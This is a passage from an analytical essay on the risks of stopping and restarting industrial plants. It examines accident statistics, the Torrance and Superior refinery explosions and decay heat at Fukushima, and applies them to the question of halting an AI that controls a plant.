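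Operators seldom practise shutdowns and restarts. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, notes that because process control and shutdown systems have improved, an operator may work at a plant for years without experiencing a transient or an emergency. Bainbridge's argument about automation applies here too, because the more reliable the plant, the less its operators know about restarting it. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) adds that operators may be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production.

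The accident most similar to a change of controller happened at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008. The company was restarting a pesticide unit after a long outage during which it had upgraded the control system. According to CSB, nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and the operators had too little training on the new controls. A runaway reaction burst a vessel and killed two people. A plant that replaced an AI with a fallback and then restarted would also be relying on an unfamiliar controller during the hardest part of the operation.

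### Where the headline figures come from

The claim that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations comes from a 1995 CCPS handbook. CSB repeats it in its digest, where a footnote traces the handbook's figure to the 1992 edition of an insurance broker's list of large property losses. That list continues as Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry*. A recent edition counts property damage, debris removal and clean-up, but not injuries, deaths or lost business. If the 1992 edition used similar rules, the figure is based on a small number of very expensive accidents from more than thirty years ago.

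It is also unclear whether "five times" compares hourly rates or total incidents. CSB says in the same passage that most incidents happen during startup, although startup is only a small part of a plant's life. If the figure compares hourly rates, a plant would have to spend more than a sixth of its time, or over two months a year, starting up for most incidents to happen then. If it compares totals, with five startup incidents for every one in normal running, a plant that spent 5% of its time starting up would have incidents during startup at about 95 times the normal hourly rate. Neither reading fits the larger samples described below, in which startup accounts for at most about a fifth of accidents.

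The "50 percent" figure has passed through more sources. CSB attributes it to a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry, and Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) repeated that attribution. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* described the study as "led by ExxonMobil". The source is a trade magazine article, Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, by two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim. They wrote it to describe a method for reviewing hazards, and they mention in passing that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has more than 50% of its process safety incidents during that time. They cite three articles that Duguid published in 1998 for this claim.

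Duguid's later paper uses an expanded version of the same database, with 1,000 major incidents. The plant was not in normal operation in 45% of them. The share varied between 37% and 50% from one period to another, with no clear trend. The 45% includes incidents during maintenance and abnormal running as well as startups and shutdowns, so the share that occurred while a plant was changing state must be smaller. Ostrowski and Keim also use "transient" broadly, to include runaway reactors, equipment running outside its design limits and leaks that have already begun. By that definition, an accident can count as transient simply because something had gone wrong before it.

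CSB's own count is much lower, at least for startups. In its 2005 bulletin, it reported that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 (8%) happened during the startup of continuous processes. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170, but 15 of the deaths were at Texas City. CSB also chooses which accidents to investigate, so its cases aren't a representative sample.

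Vaughen (2020), in *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, reviewed more than 50 incidents and sorted startups and shutdowns into ten operating modes. Because every incident happened during a startup or shutdown, the review can't show whether those periods are more dangerous than normal running. It is more useful for explaining what caused the incidents: procedures and equipment did not work as planned, something unexpected followed, and people made quick decisions without understanding the hazards.

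Other samples show the proportions better. Jarvis and Goddard's categories for 100 losses add up to 36 in normal running, 17 during maintenance and 47 in transient operation, including 19 during startup. *Trends in the Causes of Hydrocarbon Loss of Containment Accidents* (Bain, 2021) analysed 5,101 leaks that operators of British offshore installations reported between 1992 and 2019. PetroSA's *Learning from IOGP Process Safety Events 2023* (2025) covers 27 serious events in oil and gas production.

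| Source | Sample | In normal running | In startup or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duguid | 1,000 major incidents | 55% | Not given separately |
| Jarvis and Goddard | 100 losses above $50 million | 36% | 19% in startup, none in planned shutdown |
| Bain | 5,101 offshore leaks | 54% | 22% |
| PetroSA | 27 serious events | 55% | 11% in startup |
| CSB | 38 investigations | Not given | 8% in startup of continuous processes |

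It is fair to say that about half of accidents happen outside normal running, but not that half happen during startup and shutdown. For very expensive losses, the share outside normal running may be higher than half.

### From shares to rates

A share of accidents means little without the share of time that goes with it. If a fraction s of incidents falls in a fraction t of the time, the hourly rate in that period, compared with the rest of the time, is

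(s ÷ t) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − t)).

If half of incidents happen during transient operation, and it takes up 5% of the time, the incident rate is (0.5 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.95) = 19 times the rate during the rest of the time. If it takes up 10% of the time, the ratio is 9. With Duguid's 45% of incidents, the ratios are about 15 and 7. The result depends at least as much on the share of time as on the share of incidents, and nobody in these sources has measured the share of time. Ostrowski and Keim's "less than 10%" describes a typical plant, but a refinery that runs for years between major shutdowns will spend far less time in transient operation than a batch plant that starts a new reaction every day.

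Bain had the largest sample but did not calculate a rate, because the British data do not record how long installations spend in each mode. Bain still considers it clear that leaks are more frequent outside normal operation, given how short those periods are. This seems right, because startup and shutdown would be no more dangerous per hour than normal running in Bain's data only if installations spent two hours starting or stopping for every five hours of normal production.

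The data also give some support to the idea that people and procedures account for part of the difference. Operating or procedural errors contributed to 59% of the leaks during startup and shutdown, compared with 40% of those in normal production. Leaks in the two groups were similarly severe, with about 4% of each in the most serious category. But more workers tend to be nearby during unusual operations, so a leak of the same size can hurt more people.

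### Planned startups and emergency trips

For someone deciding whether to halt an AI, the relevant event is an unplanned stop from full operation, but the figures above mostly cover other events. Jarvis and Goddard come closest to counting such stops separately. Of their 47 transient losses, 19 occurred during startup and nine while crews were switching between pieces of equipment, such as storage tanks or reactors. None occurred during a planned shutdown. Four followed a power failure, two an equipment trip, one a loss of steam and one a loss of cooling water.

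The small count of two out of 100 doesn't show that trips are safe, because it leaves out how many trips took place without a loss. It also doesn't separate trips in response to real danger from spurious ones. A trip also leads to a restart. Jarvis and Goddard say the startup losses mostly happened during planned startups, but they don't record what had stopped each plant beforehand, so an accident that began with a trip could be counted as a startup loss. Bain's data combine startup with shutdown, and Duguid's published totals combine both with maintenance. None of these datasets gives an accident rate for emergency shutdowns or for spurious trips.

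Restarting is probably harder after a trip than after a planned shutdown. In a planned shutdown, the crew can empty vessels, flush pipes and cool the equipment gradually, but a trip may leave material wherever it was. CCPS distinguishes emergency shutdowns that end in the plant's normal idle state from those that end in a different safe state, and a startup procedure written for the first may not suit the second. CSB recommends written procedures specifically for starting up after an emergency shutdown.

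### Weighing false trips against missed ones

In a modern plant, most automatic trips are carried out by a safety instrumented system, which CCPS defines as a "separate and independent" combination of sensors, logic and final elements, usually valves that cut off fuel or feed. Because the system has its own sensors and valves, it should still work if the main controller is wrong or has been switched off. An AI-run plant would need that independence, because otherwise switching off the AI would also disable the trips.

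An automatic shutdown system can fail by tripping the plant when nothing is wrong or by missing a real danger. Making one failure rarer often makes the other more common. For example, if a valve needs electric power to stay open, a broken wire can't keep it from closing in an emergency, but the break will close the valve even when there is no danger. Designers also affect how often each failure happens by choosing how many sensors to install and how many must agree before the plant trips.

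Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real danger and gives a false signal once every ten years, and that technicians take a day to find and repair the fault behind each false signal. Suppose too that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
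| Two sensors, either one trips the plant | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | About 18,000 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 6,000 years |

The very long intervals are unrealistic because one mistake, such as a wrong calibration, can affect all the sensors at once. But the ranking of the options still shows why designers often use three sensors and require two to agree. This arrangement misses far fewer dangers than a single sensor and hardly ever trips on one false signal.

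A designer can compare the options by estimating the expected harm per year from each as d × m × M + f × T, where d is the number of real dangers per year, m is the chance of missing one, M is the harm from a missed danger, f is the number of false trips per year and T is the harm from a false trip. If T is zero, the best option in the table is two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, because it misses the fewest dangers. With one real danger every ten years, three sensors become the better choice once a false trip does more than about one ten-thousandth as much harm as a missed danger.

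The formula also omits the risk that people will disable a system that keeps interrupting them with false trips. Jarvis and Goddard found that a safety device was unavailable or had failed in 19 of their 100 losses. The cause was poor testing or maintenance in 13 cases, and somebody had deliberately bypassed the device in the other six. They explain that when a trip has a design or maintenance fault, bypassing it is often the only way to keep the plant running, and that the bypass can become permanent. People would probably also bypass an AI off-switch that often stopped a plant for no good reason.

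Bypassing a safety interlock can be fatal. At Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, in 2004, an operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one, which was full and under pressure. An interlock held its bottom valve shut. The plant kept air hoses for overriding the interlock in an emergency, and the operator seems to have used them. The reactor's contents escaped and exploded, killing five people.

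### When a dangerous shutdown is still the right choice

Even if shutdowns are many times more dangerous per hour than normal running, that doesn't mean plants should shut down less. A plant that trips was probably already in trouble. Without the trip, some of the accidents that followed would still have happened, and some would have been worse. A plant that has just tripped on high pressure should be compared with the same plant at the same pressure without a trip. Comparing it with a healthy plant running normally makes the shutdown look more dangerous than it was.

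The evidence on slow or missing stops supports this reply. In 25 of the 100 losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied, the plant had no remotely operated valves for isolating a leak, and the resulting delay in isolation or shutdown made the loss significantly larger. They suspect the true proportion is much higher. These cases aren't directly comparable with the two losses that followed equipment trips, because they concern what happened after an accident had begun, but they are a strong reason not to hesitate once something is leaking. Clarke, who works for the insurer Swiss Re, regards transient operations as the main source of operating losses, but he still wants plants not to penalise operators for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for comfort.

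The reply does not cover spurious trips, where the plant could have kept running safely and no benefit offsets any harm from the stop. Nor does it fully cover stops that people order for reasons outside the plant. Suppose a government suspends an AI model because it has helped somebody attack a hospital network, and a refinery with normal pressures and temperatures happens to run on the same model. The order may be justified, but it affects the refinery physically just as a spurious trip would, and the benefit goes to somebody else. Whoever gives the order would have to count the risk to the refinery among the order's possible harms.

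Deciding whether it is safer to stop a plant or keep it running requires comparing the total expected harm from shutting down, standing idle and restarting with the expected harm from running on in the same condition. Nuclear engineers make this comparison formally. Doing the same for refineries and chemical plants would require records of every trip, including the great majority that ended without an accident, with the reason for each and the hours spent in each mode until the plant was running steadily again. Spurious trips would be especially informative because a faulty sensor stops the plant more or less at random. Researchers could estimate the harm from stopping itself by comparing accidents in the days after a spurious trip with those in an equal period of normal running at the same plant. Cases in which a trip failed or somebody had bypassed it would help them estimate the harm from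 running on.

Until someone collects such data, a rough calculation can indicate the size of the risk. If a plant has one major accident per 1,000 years of normal running, and stopping and restarting takes three days at 19 times the normal hourly accident rate, each stop adds as much risk as 18 × 72 = 1,296 hours, or 54 days, of normal running. This is about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a major accident. Stopping is worthwhile if it has a greater chance than this of preventing an accident of similar size. That chance would easily be high enough if the operator had good reason to think that an AI controller had gone wrong. But stopping the plant every month as a precaution would nearly triple its yearly risk. At 9 times the normal rate, monthly stops would raise the yearly risk by about 80%.

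The added risk of startups and shutdowns isn't fixed, because plants can look for hazards in the procedures beforehand. Plants usually look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the design and asks what could deviate from its intended value. Clarke notes that these studies often concentrate on steady running. The method that Ostrowski and Keim describe instead goes through the written procedure for a startup or shutdown and examines who performs each risky step, when, and for how long. By late 2008, ExxonMobil had analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 of these procedure-based studies.

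## Two refinery explosions in units that were not running

Reviewing written procedures won't reveal the hazards of an operation that has no written procedure. ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had instructions for putting its catalytic cracking unit into standby and for returning it to normal operation, but none for keeping it safe in between. In February 2015, after almost two days in standby, part of the unit exploded. Three years later, a unit of the same kind exploded at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, about four hours into a planned shutdown. In both cases, the oil supply had already stopped when a worn valve that was supposed to be closed let fuel and air mix.

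The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) described the explosions in two final reports, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) and *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022).

### How a catalytic cracker works

A fluid catalytic cracking unit, or cracker, breaks the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones, mainly to make gasoline. The catalyst is a fine powder, mostly clay and aluminium oxide, that flows like a liquid when gas blows through it. Hot catalyst meets the oil at the bottom of a tall pipe. The oil vaporises and cracks on the way up, in about two seconds, and the mixture enters a vessel called the reactor. There the vapour separates from the catalyst and goes to the main column, a tower that sorts it into products by boiling point.

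The reaction leaves a crust of carbon on the catalyst. This spent catalyst drops through a slide valve into a second vessel, the regenerator, where a blower supplies air and the carbon burns off at about 1,300 degrees Fahrenheit. The clean, reheated catalyst then returns through another slide valve and mixes with fresh oil.

The unit therefore has a hydrocarbon side (the reactor and the main column) and an air side (the regenerator and its exhaust ducts). If hydrocarbon vapour and air mix in the right proportions, any spark can make them explode. Yet the two sides are connected, because the catalyst has to pass between them.

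In a running unit, pressure keeps air and hydrocarbons apart. At Superior, the regenerator normally ran at about 3 psi above the reactor, which by itself would push air into the reactor. But the catalyst standing above the spent-catalyst valve pressed down with about 9 psi, leaving a difference of about 6 psi that kept the air out. If the catalyst drains away, the remaining 3 psi pushes air into the reactor. A running unit also has some protection against hydrocarbons leaking into the air side, because the regenerator is hot enough to burn them. Both protections disappear after the unit stops.

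### How operators stop one

Operators replace the lost protection with steam. CSB describes the sequence recommended by UOP, which licensed Superior's design. Operators cut off the oil but keep feeding steam into the reactor until its pressure is about 2 psi above the regenerator's and higher than the main column's. Any leak then carries steam outwards, so air can't enter the reactor from the regenerator, and hydrocarbons can't enter from the main column. They also pass a small stream of natural gas or a similar gas through the main column to the flare, to sweep out any air that does get in. Meanwhile, they remove the catalyst and use the air blower to cool the regenerator to about 300 degrees, which takes several hours.

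Workers can insert a blind, a metal plate that closes the pipe between the reactor and the main column, only near the end of a shutdown. Until then, no solid barrier separates fuel from air, and most of the safeguards require an operator to act. The cracker is the kind of equipment that the IEC's note on safe states describes as safe only while it is continuously controlled.

### Torrance: two days in "Safe Park"

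The stop at Torrance began as a trip. Exhaust gas from the regenerator drove a turbine called the expander, which helped power the air blower. Catalyst dust had built up on the turbine's blades and made it vibrate. At 12:50 p.m. on 16 February 2015 the vibration reached its limit, and the control system put the unit into a standby mode that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. It closed both slide valves, cut off the oil, shut down the blower and the expander, and sent steam into the reactor. Hydrocarbons stayed in the main column and kept circulating through its cooling loops. The electrostatic precipitator stayed on. It removes dust from the exhaust gas with electrically charged plates, which give off sparks.

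Safe Park relied on two barriers. Catalyst was supposed to pile up on the closed slide valves and plug them, and steam was supposed to keep the reactor's pressure above the main column's.

The plug failed within minutes. Flowing catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of the spent-catalyst valve during six years of use, longer than the four to five years between overhauls that ExxonMobil's documents assumed. The catalyst ran through the closed valve. ExxonMobil classed the valve as safety-critical but tested it by partly closing it while the unit was running, which showed that the valve could move, but not that it could seal.

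After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to open it for inspection. Workers could not isolate it in the normal way during Safe Park because of the piping, so the managers reused a "Variance", a written permission to depart from the safety rules. Engineers had prepared it for the same job in 2012. One manager took it to five others individually for approval, and none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as before. CSB later compared the two occasions.

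| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for catalyst to drain below the reactor's level sensors | 20 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Pressure from catalyst resting on the closed valve | About 5 psi | About 0 |
| Steam fed up the riser, the pipe into the reactor | About 7,000 pounds an hour | About 7,500 pounds an hour |
| Main column pressure, above atmospheric | About 4 psi | 9 to 10 psi |

The main column's pressure was higher in 2015 than in 2012 because a leaking heat exchanger let light hydrocarbons into hot oil, where they vaporised. The steam flow was also slightly higher in 2015, so the success in 2012 was weak evidence of how much steam was needed. CSB could not tell from the data whether steam had kept the reactor's pressure high enough even in 2012, and that success may have been due entirely to the catalyst plug.

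On the morning of 18 February, workers went to fit a blind beside the expander and found steam blowing out of the open joint. It had come from the reactor through the worn valve. A manager wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", but the work went on. A supervisor had the riser steam cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500 so that the workers could get closer. The Variance allowed as little as 2,000, but nobody had done a calculation to support that figure. An operator told CSB that they had asked whether it should be much higher, and that a supervisor had said the engineers had looked at it.

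With less steam, the reactor's pressure fell below the main column's. Hydrocarbons flowed back into the reactor, through the worn valve and along the exhaust ducts towards the precipitator. The regenerator was too cool to burn them. A hazard study in 2006 had warned that flammable vapour might reach the precipitator, and the refinery had responded by installing carbon monoxide detectors. Staff assumed that stray hydrocarbons would partly burn on the way and produce carbon monoxide. That was reasonable only when the regenerator was hot, so the detectors missed the hydrocarbons.

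A maintenance supervisor's personal hydrogen sulphide alarm gave the first warning at 8:07 a.m. At about 8:40 several more alarms went off. Operators began to evacuate the unit and raised the riser steam to 35,000 pounds an hour, but it was too late to stop hydrocarbons that had already passed the valve. The precipitator exploded at 8:48.

Four contractors sought first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing. The accident could have been far worse, because a large piece of debris landed on scaffolding within a few feet of two tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at a concentration of 30 parts per million in air. The precipitator stood about 80 feet from the unit that used the acid, but ExxonMobil had studied the risk only to units within 50 feet. The company refused to give CSB documents about its safeguards against an acid release, arguing that they were outside the investigation's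 scope. CSB's web page *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* lists the near miss as not yet evaluated. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, costing California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

Managers could have shut the unit down completely once they knew that the plug was missing. CSB found that they kept it in Safe Park partly because restarting from there is quicker, and partly because they believed that a full shutdown, as a non-routine operation, could expose workers to greater hazards. Accident records give that belief some support. But the managers needed to compare the hazards of a shutdown with those of a standby that relied on one unmeasured barrier, and nobody did. They also had no procedure that specified when to abandon standby.

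### Superior: air in the wrong vessels

On 26 April 2018 the Superior refinery was shutting down for planned maintenance, as it did about every five years, with 800 to 900 people on site. The operator at the control board, who had never shut down the cracker before, cut off the oil at about 5:40 a.m. and by 5:48 had commanded both slide valves to close. The screen showed the spent-catalyst valve still 2% open. Field operators tightened it by hand, but catalyst kept draining through, and by 6:16 the level indicator showed none left in the reactor. This valve, too, was badly worn after five years of use.

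The refinery's procedure required operators to keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor, the opposite of UOP's instructions. The blower that was cooling the regenerator supplied the pressure, and until about 9:00 the regenerator stayed between 3 and 10 psi above the reactor. This pushed air up through the worn valve into the reactor, and the air then flowed with steam to the main column. The steam condensed there, and a compressor that was still running drew the remaining air into the gas concentration unit, a group of vessels that separates gasoline from lighter products and still contained flammable gas. At about 9:00, as the pressure in these vessels fell, an automatic outlet valve closed and trapped the air inside.

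CSB calculated that an explosion needed only 0.2% of the air the blowers had sent into the regenerator over four hours, or 1.4% of the air from the last hour alone. Iron sulphide heats up on contact with air, and deposits of it inside the vessels probably ignited the mixture. The refinery had planned to neutralise these deposits with chemicals later in the shutdown. At about 9:58, roughly two hours before operators expected to fit the blind, two of the vessels exploded.

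The vessels were made of an old grade of steel that shattered instead of tearing open. More than a hundred fragments flew as far as 1,200 feet, and one punctured a tank of hot asphalt about 200 feet away. About 17,000 barrels poured out and spread through the refinery. Staff hesitated to cool the asphalt with water, which can turn to steam violently on contact with hot oil. The asphalt caught fire around noon, and firefighters put out the main blaze shortly before 7 p.m.

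Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, but nobody died. Many contractors were on a scheduled break, and some were in blast-resistant buildings. Damage to the refinery came to about $550 million. The city evacuated 2,507 residents because of the smoke and the hydrofluoric acid stored at the refinery. The acid tank was 150 feet from the explosion, closer than the asphalt tank that the debris hit. Nearby Duluth, across the state line in Minnesota, advised its residents to stay indoors overnight.

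### What people believed, and what they could have checked

Slide valves aren't airtight even when new, because their parts need gaps of around 0.04 to 0.06 inches to allow for heat expansion. But employees at Superior, from operators to senior managers, told CSB that closed slide valves kept air out of the reactor. Several said a plug of catalyst sealed the valve.

The operators also thought that high pressure in the regenerator was protecting them. It does protect against what happened at Torrance, because hydrocarbons can't flow towards a higher pressure, but it also pushes air towards the fuel. Steam protects against both kinds of leak because it puts the highest pressure between the air and the fuel.

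The instruments at Superior would not have made this easy to discover. The gauge for the pressure difference between the regenerator and the reactor read zero whenever the reactor's pressure was higher, so operators could not have used it to confirm a proper steam barrier. Its range had not changed since the original 1961 specification. The gauge across the spent-catalyst valve also could not read below zero, so it could not show air pushing back through the valve. It read zero for about a third of the time between the start of the shutdown and the explosion, but staff were used to losing that reading during shutdowns. The unit had no instrument for detecting oxygen in the main column.

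Even so, people in the control room could see the most important fact, which was that the regenerator's pressure was well above the main column's. The board operator was deliberately keeping it there. Better gauges would not have helped anyone who didn't know which pressure was supposed to be higher.

Another clue came from the refinery's boilers, which burned gas from the cracker and other units. Before 8:00 a.m., their operator reported that the oxygen in their exhaust had risen from 3% to as much as 6%. A technician came to look at the analysers, and by 8:30 the readings were back to normal. CSB concluded that air from the cracker was the likely cause, but nobody at the time connected the boiler readings with the shutdown in another part of the refinery.

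At Torrance, people knew more about the state of the unit and could have checked one of its barriers. In 2012, engineers compared pressure readings to confirm that catalyst was resting on the valve. The same readings were available in 2015, but the managers did not monitor them. The steam barrier was harder to check, because the pressure sensors on the main column could not show accurately whether the reactor's pressure was higher. Staff relied on the steam flow instead, so they knew how much steam they were supplying but not whether it was enough. The CSB suggested a gauge that measures the pressure difference directly, and a limit below which the unit would shut down completely.

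Both refineries had looked for hazards of this kind, but mostly in a running unit. ExxonMobil's review of valve wear listed only a financial consequence. A 2016 study at Superior identified 39 ways flow between the two sides could reverse, none of them during startup or shutdown. The main protection it listed against most of these was a system that automatically closed the slide valves. In a shutdown, the operators have already closed those valves, so the system adds no further protection.

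Air-pollution rules also gave both refineries a reason to leave equipment on after the stop. Torrance kept its precipitator running in Safe Park to catch catalyst dust, and the precipitator supplied the spark for the explosion. Superior kept a compressor running, partly to avoid burning gas at the flare, and the compressor moved the air to the fuel. CSB points out that the flaring rules required refineries only to minimise emissions, so they still allowed the flaring that a safe shutdown needs.

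### What CSB recommended, and how much of it reached Superior

After Torrance, CSB asked ExxonMobil to write procedures for every mode of operation, including standby, and to make sure safety-critical equipment works in each. It also wanted a mixed team, including an experienced operator, to review any departure from the safety rules. CSB asked the refinery's new owner to prevent ignition inside the precipitator. It asked a trade association to bring cracker engineers together to discuss the accident.

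These changes came slowly. CSB accepted ExxonMobil's response on written procedures in January 2021, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). The summary also reports that the new owner wrote a Safe Park procedure with a suitable steam barrier and changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops.

The Torrance report came out in May 2017, less than a year before the explosion at Superior, and the trade association discussed the Torrance accident at a conference later that year. Managers at Superior applied part of the lesson from Torrance by repeatedly telling operators not to hesitate to switch off the precipitator, even if it meant an emissions penalty. On the morning of the shutdown, the board operator switched it off at about 5:30, before cutting off the oil.

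But the staff had learned that a precipitator can ignite stray hydrocarbons, and had missed that the steam barrier had failed and let the hydrocarbons reach it. They didn't realise that air could also flow the other way, into vessels with no precipitator. A manual already in the refinery's files, probably dating from about 1960, explained that the reactor's pressure should be higher than the regenerator's, so that a leaking valve would put steam into the regenerator "rather than air into the reactor". No process engineer or outside expert had reviewed the refinery's procedure for at least 25 years.

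CSB's recommendations after the Superior explosion were more specific about physical safeguards. CSB asked the refinery to establish a steam barrier and a gas purge, to monitor pressures and check that oxygen was not building up, and to write down what operators should do if a slide valve leaks or won't close. It also wanted board operators to practise on a simulator. Because no industry publication set basic safety expectations for all crackers, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute to produce one. A general instruction to write a standby procedure might not have prevented the explosion, since Superior already had a written shutdown procedure and it was wrong.

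### Limits of the comparison

No AI was involved in either accident, and stopping the units was only one of the causes. Both refineries had let a valve wear out. At Torrance, steam alone had apparently kept the unit safe for well over a day and a half, until people reduced the steam to make maintenance easier. At Superior, the unit might have shut down without incident, even with its worn valve, if the operators had followed UOP's instructions.

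Two accidents also can't show how often a stopped cracker becomes dangerous. The Torrance unit had gone through Safe Park without an accident in 2012. Superior had probably never used a steam barrier in a shutdown, and staff could not remember the catalyst ever draining completely before. Earlier shutdowns may have succeeded only because enough catalyst stayed on the valve.

We can only guess how an AI would have changed these events. A controller monitoring the whole refinery might have linked the boilers' oxygen readings to the shutdown, but if people had just halted that controller, its fallback would have had to do so. Neither the controller nor the fallback could have read a negative pressure from the gauge, which did not go below zero.

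## Nuclear reactors, which must be cooled after they stop

The units at Torrance and Superior exploded because nothing reliably kept fuel and air apart after they stopped. A nuclear reactor has a different problem because its fuel keeps producing heat after the stop, and nobody can switch that heat off. Engineers can predict the heat well, and they give each reactor several systems for removing it. Nuclear specialists have also calculated whether it is safer to stop a plant with a particular fault or keep it running, which refineries lack the data to do.

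### What a scram stops

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb neutrons. In a scram, the protection system or an operator inserts all the rods within a few seconds, and the chain reaction dies out.

The mechanism that inserts the control rods is fail-safe. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods drop in if the power fails. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, and water stored under pressure pushes them up without electricity.

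The fragments of the split nuclei stay in the fuel. Most are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, whatever the control rods do. The fragments have half-lives ranging from fractions of a second to many years, and the combined heat from one burst of fissions falls roughly as time to the power −1.2. Adding up the heat left by every moment of a run that lasted T seconds gives an approximation named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

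P/P0 = 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P0 is the reactor's power before the stop, and P is the decay heat t seconds afterwards. A reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat can generate about 1,000 MW of electricity. If it has run for a year, T is about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after the stop, t^−0.2 is 0.194 and (t + T)^−0.2 is 0.032. The decay heat is then 0.066 × 0.162, or 1.07% of full power, which is about 32 MW.

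| Time since the stop | Share of full power | Decay heat | Boiling water it turns to steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW | 129 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 51 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 23 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 7.6 MW | 12 tonnes an hour |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4.2 MW | 7 tonnes an hour |

The last column assumes water at atmospheric pressure. Designers use more exact methods, but the approximation is good enough to show the scale of the problem.

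A scram removes nearly all of the power almost at once. The decay heat released over the first day equals only the heat from about nine minutes at full power. If a reactor lost its cooling while the chain reaction continued at full power, it would boil away 100 tonnes of water in 75 seconds. Starting an hour after a scram, decay heat would take about two hours and 20 minutes to boil away the same amount. That extra time is the main reason a scram is the right response to so many faults.

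But the remaining heat falls slowly. It drops by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day. After a month the reactor still needs several tonnes of water an hour, or a system that carries the heat away without boiling water, so someone has to keep the cooling going for weeks.

### Fukushima Daiichi: three reactors that stopped as designed

On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan were running, and the other three were already shut down for inspection. At 14:46 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast, and within about a minute the three running reactors had shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. For the next 50 minutes the shutdown went largely to plan.

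Then a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over the sea wall. It wrecked the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling and flooded most of the diesel generators and switchboards. By 15:41, Units 1 to 3 had no AC power. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, so their control room went dark and most of its gauges stopped working. By the formula above, Unit 1 was still producing about 15 MW of heat then, and the larger Units 2 and 3 about 27 MW each.

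Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed open valves but no pump. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes inside a tank of water, condensed and ran back down by gravity. The system had started automatically after the earthquake, but it was cooling the reactor faster than the operating limits allowed, so the operators had been turning it on and off by hand. It was off when the wave arrived. The loss of battery power also appears to have triggered a protective circuit that closes the valves in case a pipe has broken. This design protects against a leak, but it is dangerous when the reactor needs cooling. With no gauges, staff were unsure for hours whether the system was working. The water probably fell below the top of the fuel about three hours after the scram, and the fuel was melting that evening.

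Unit 3 kept battery power for longer and used pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. At 02:42 on 13 March, the operators stopped the last of these pumps because they feared that low steam pressure would damage it. They planned to switch to a diesel fire pump, which could inject water only after they lowered the reactor's pressure, but they did not first make sure that the switch would work. The batteries were too weak to open the relief valves needed to lower the pressure, and the operators could not restart the steam-driven pump. The reactor got no water for more than six hours.

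At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for almost three days with no battery power to control it, then failed on 14 March. The fuel in all three reactors melted. The fuel's hot metal casing reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which blew apart the buildings of Unit 1 on 12 March and Unit 3 on 14 March. On 15 March, hydrogen that had leaked from Unit 3 exploded in the building of Unit 4, whose reactor had no fuel.

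More than 150,000 people left their homes. The government did not announce that the reactors had reached a state of cold shutdown until December 2011, and more than a decade later the plant's owner was still pumping water over the melted fuel.

Units 5 and 6, on the same site, also had fuel in their reactors but did not melt down. One air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived the flood, and workers ran a cable from it to Unit 5. Both reactors had also been shut down for weeks or months, so they produced much less heat and the staff had more time.

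The scram was still the right step, because without it the fuel would have overheated in minutes. It cut heat output by about 99% within the first hour, but the remaining heat was enough to destroy three reactors once a single wave had disabled both the pumps and most of their power sources.

### How dangerous an ordinary trip is

Reactors trip regularly, and nearly all of them cool down without trouble; Fukushima was an exception. Risk analysts nevertheless treat every trip as an initiating event, meaning one that can start an accident. Their models branch at each system that should respond, according to whether the rods went in, whether water is still reaching the reactor, and, if not, whether the emergency pumps started. If the pumps failed, the next branch is whether the operators restored one in time. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in damaged fuel, then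 add the results to get the conditional core-damage probability, which is the chance of serious fuel damage given that the trip has happened.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates this figure for events at American plants to find those that came closest to an accident. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event normally counts as a precursor, or near-accident, if the probability is at least one in a million. The threshold is higher at plants where a permanent loss of the normal water supply, or of the condenser that turns steam back into water, would by itself bring the probability above one in a million. Since 1988 the threshold has excluded uncomplicated trips, in which no safety equipment fails.

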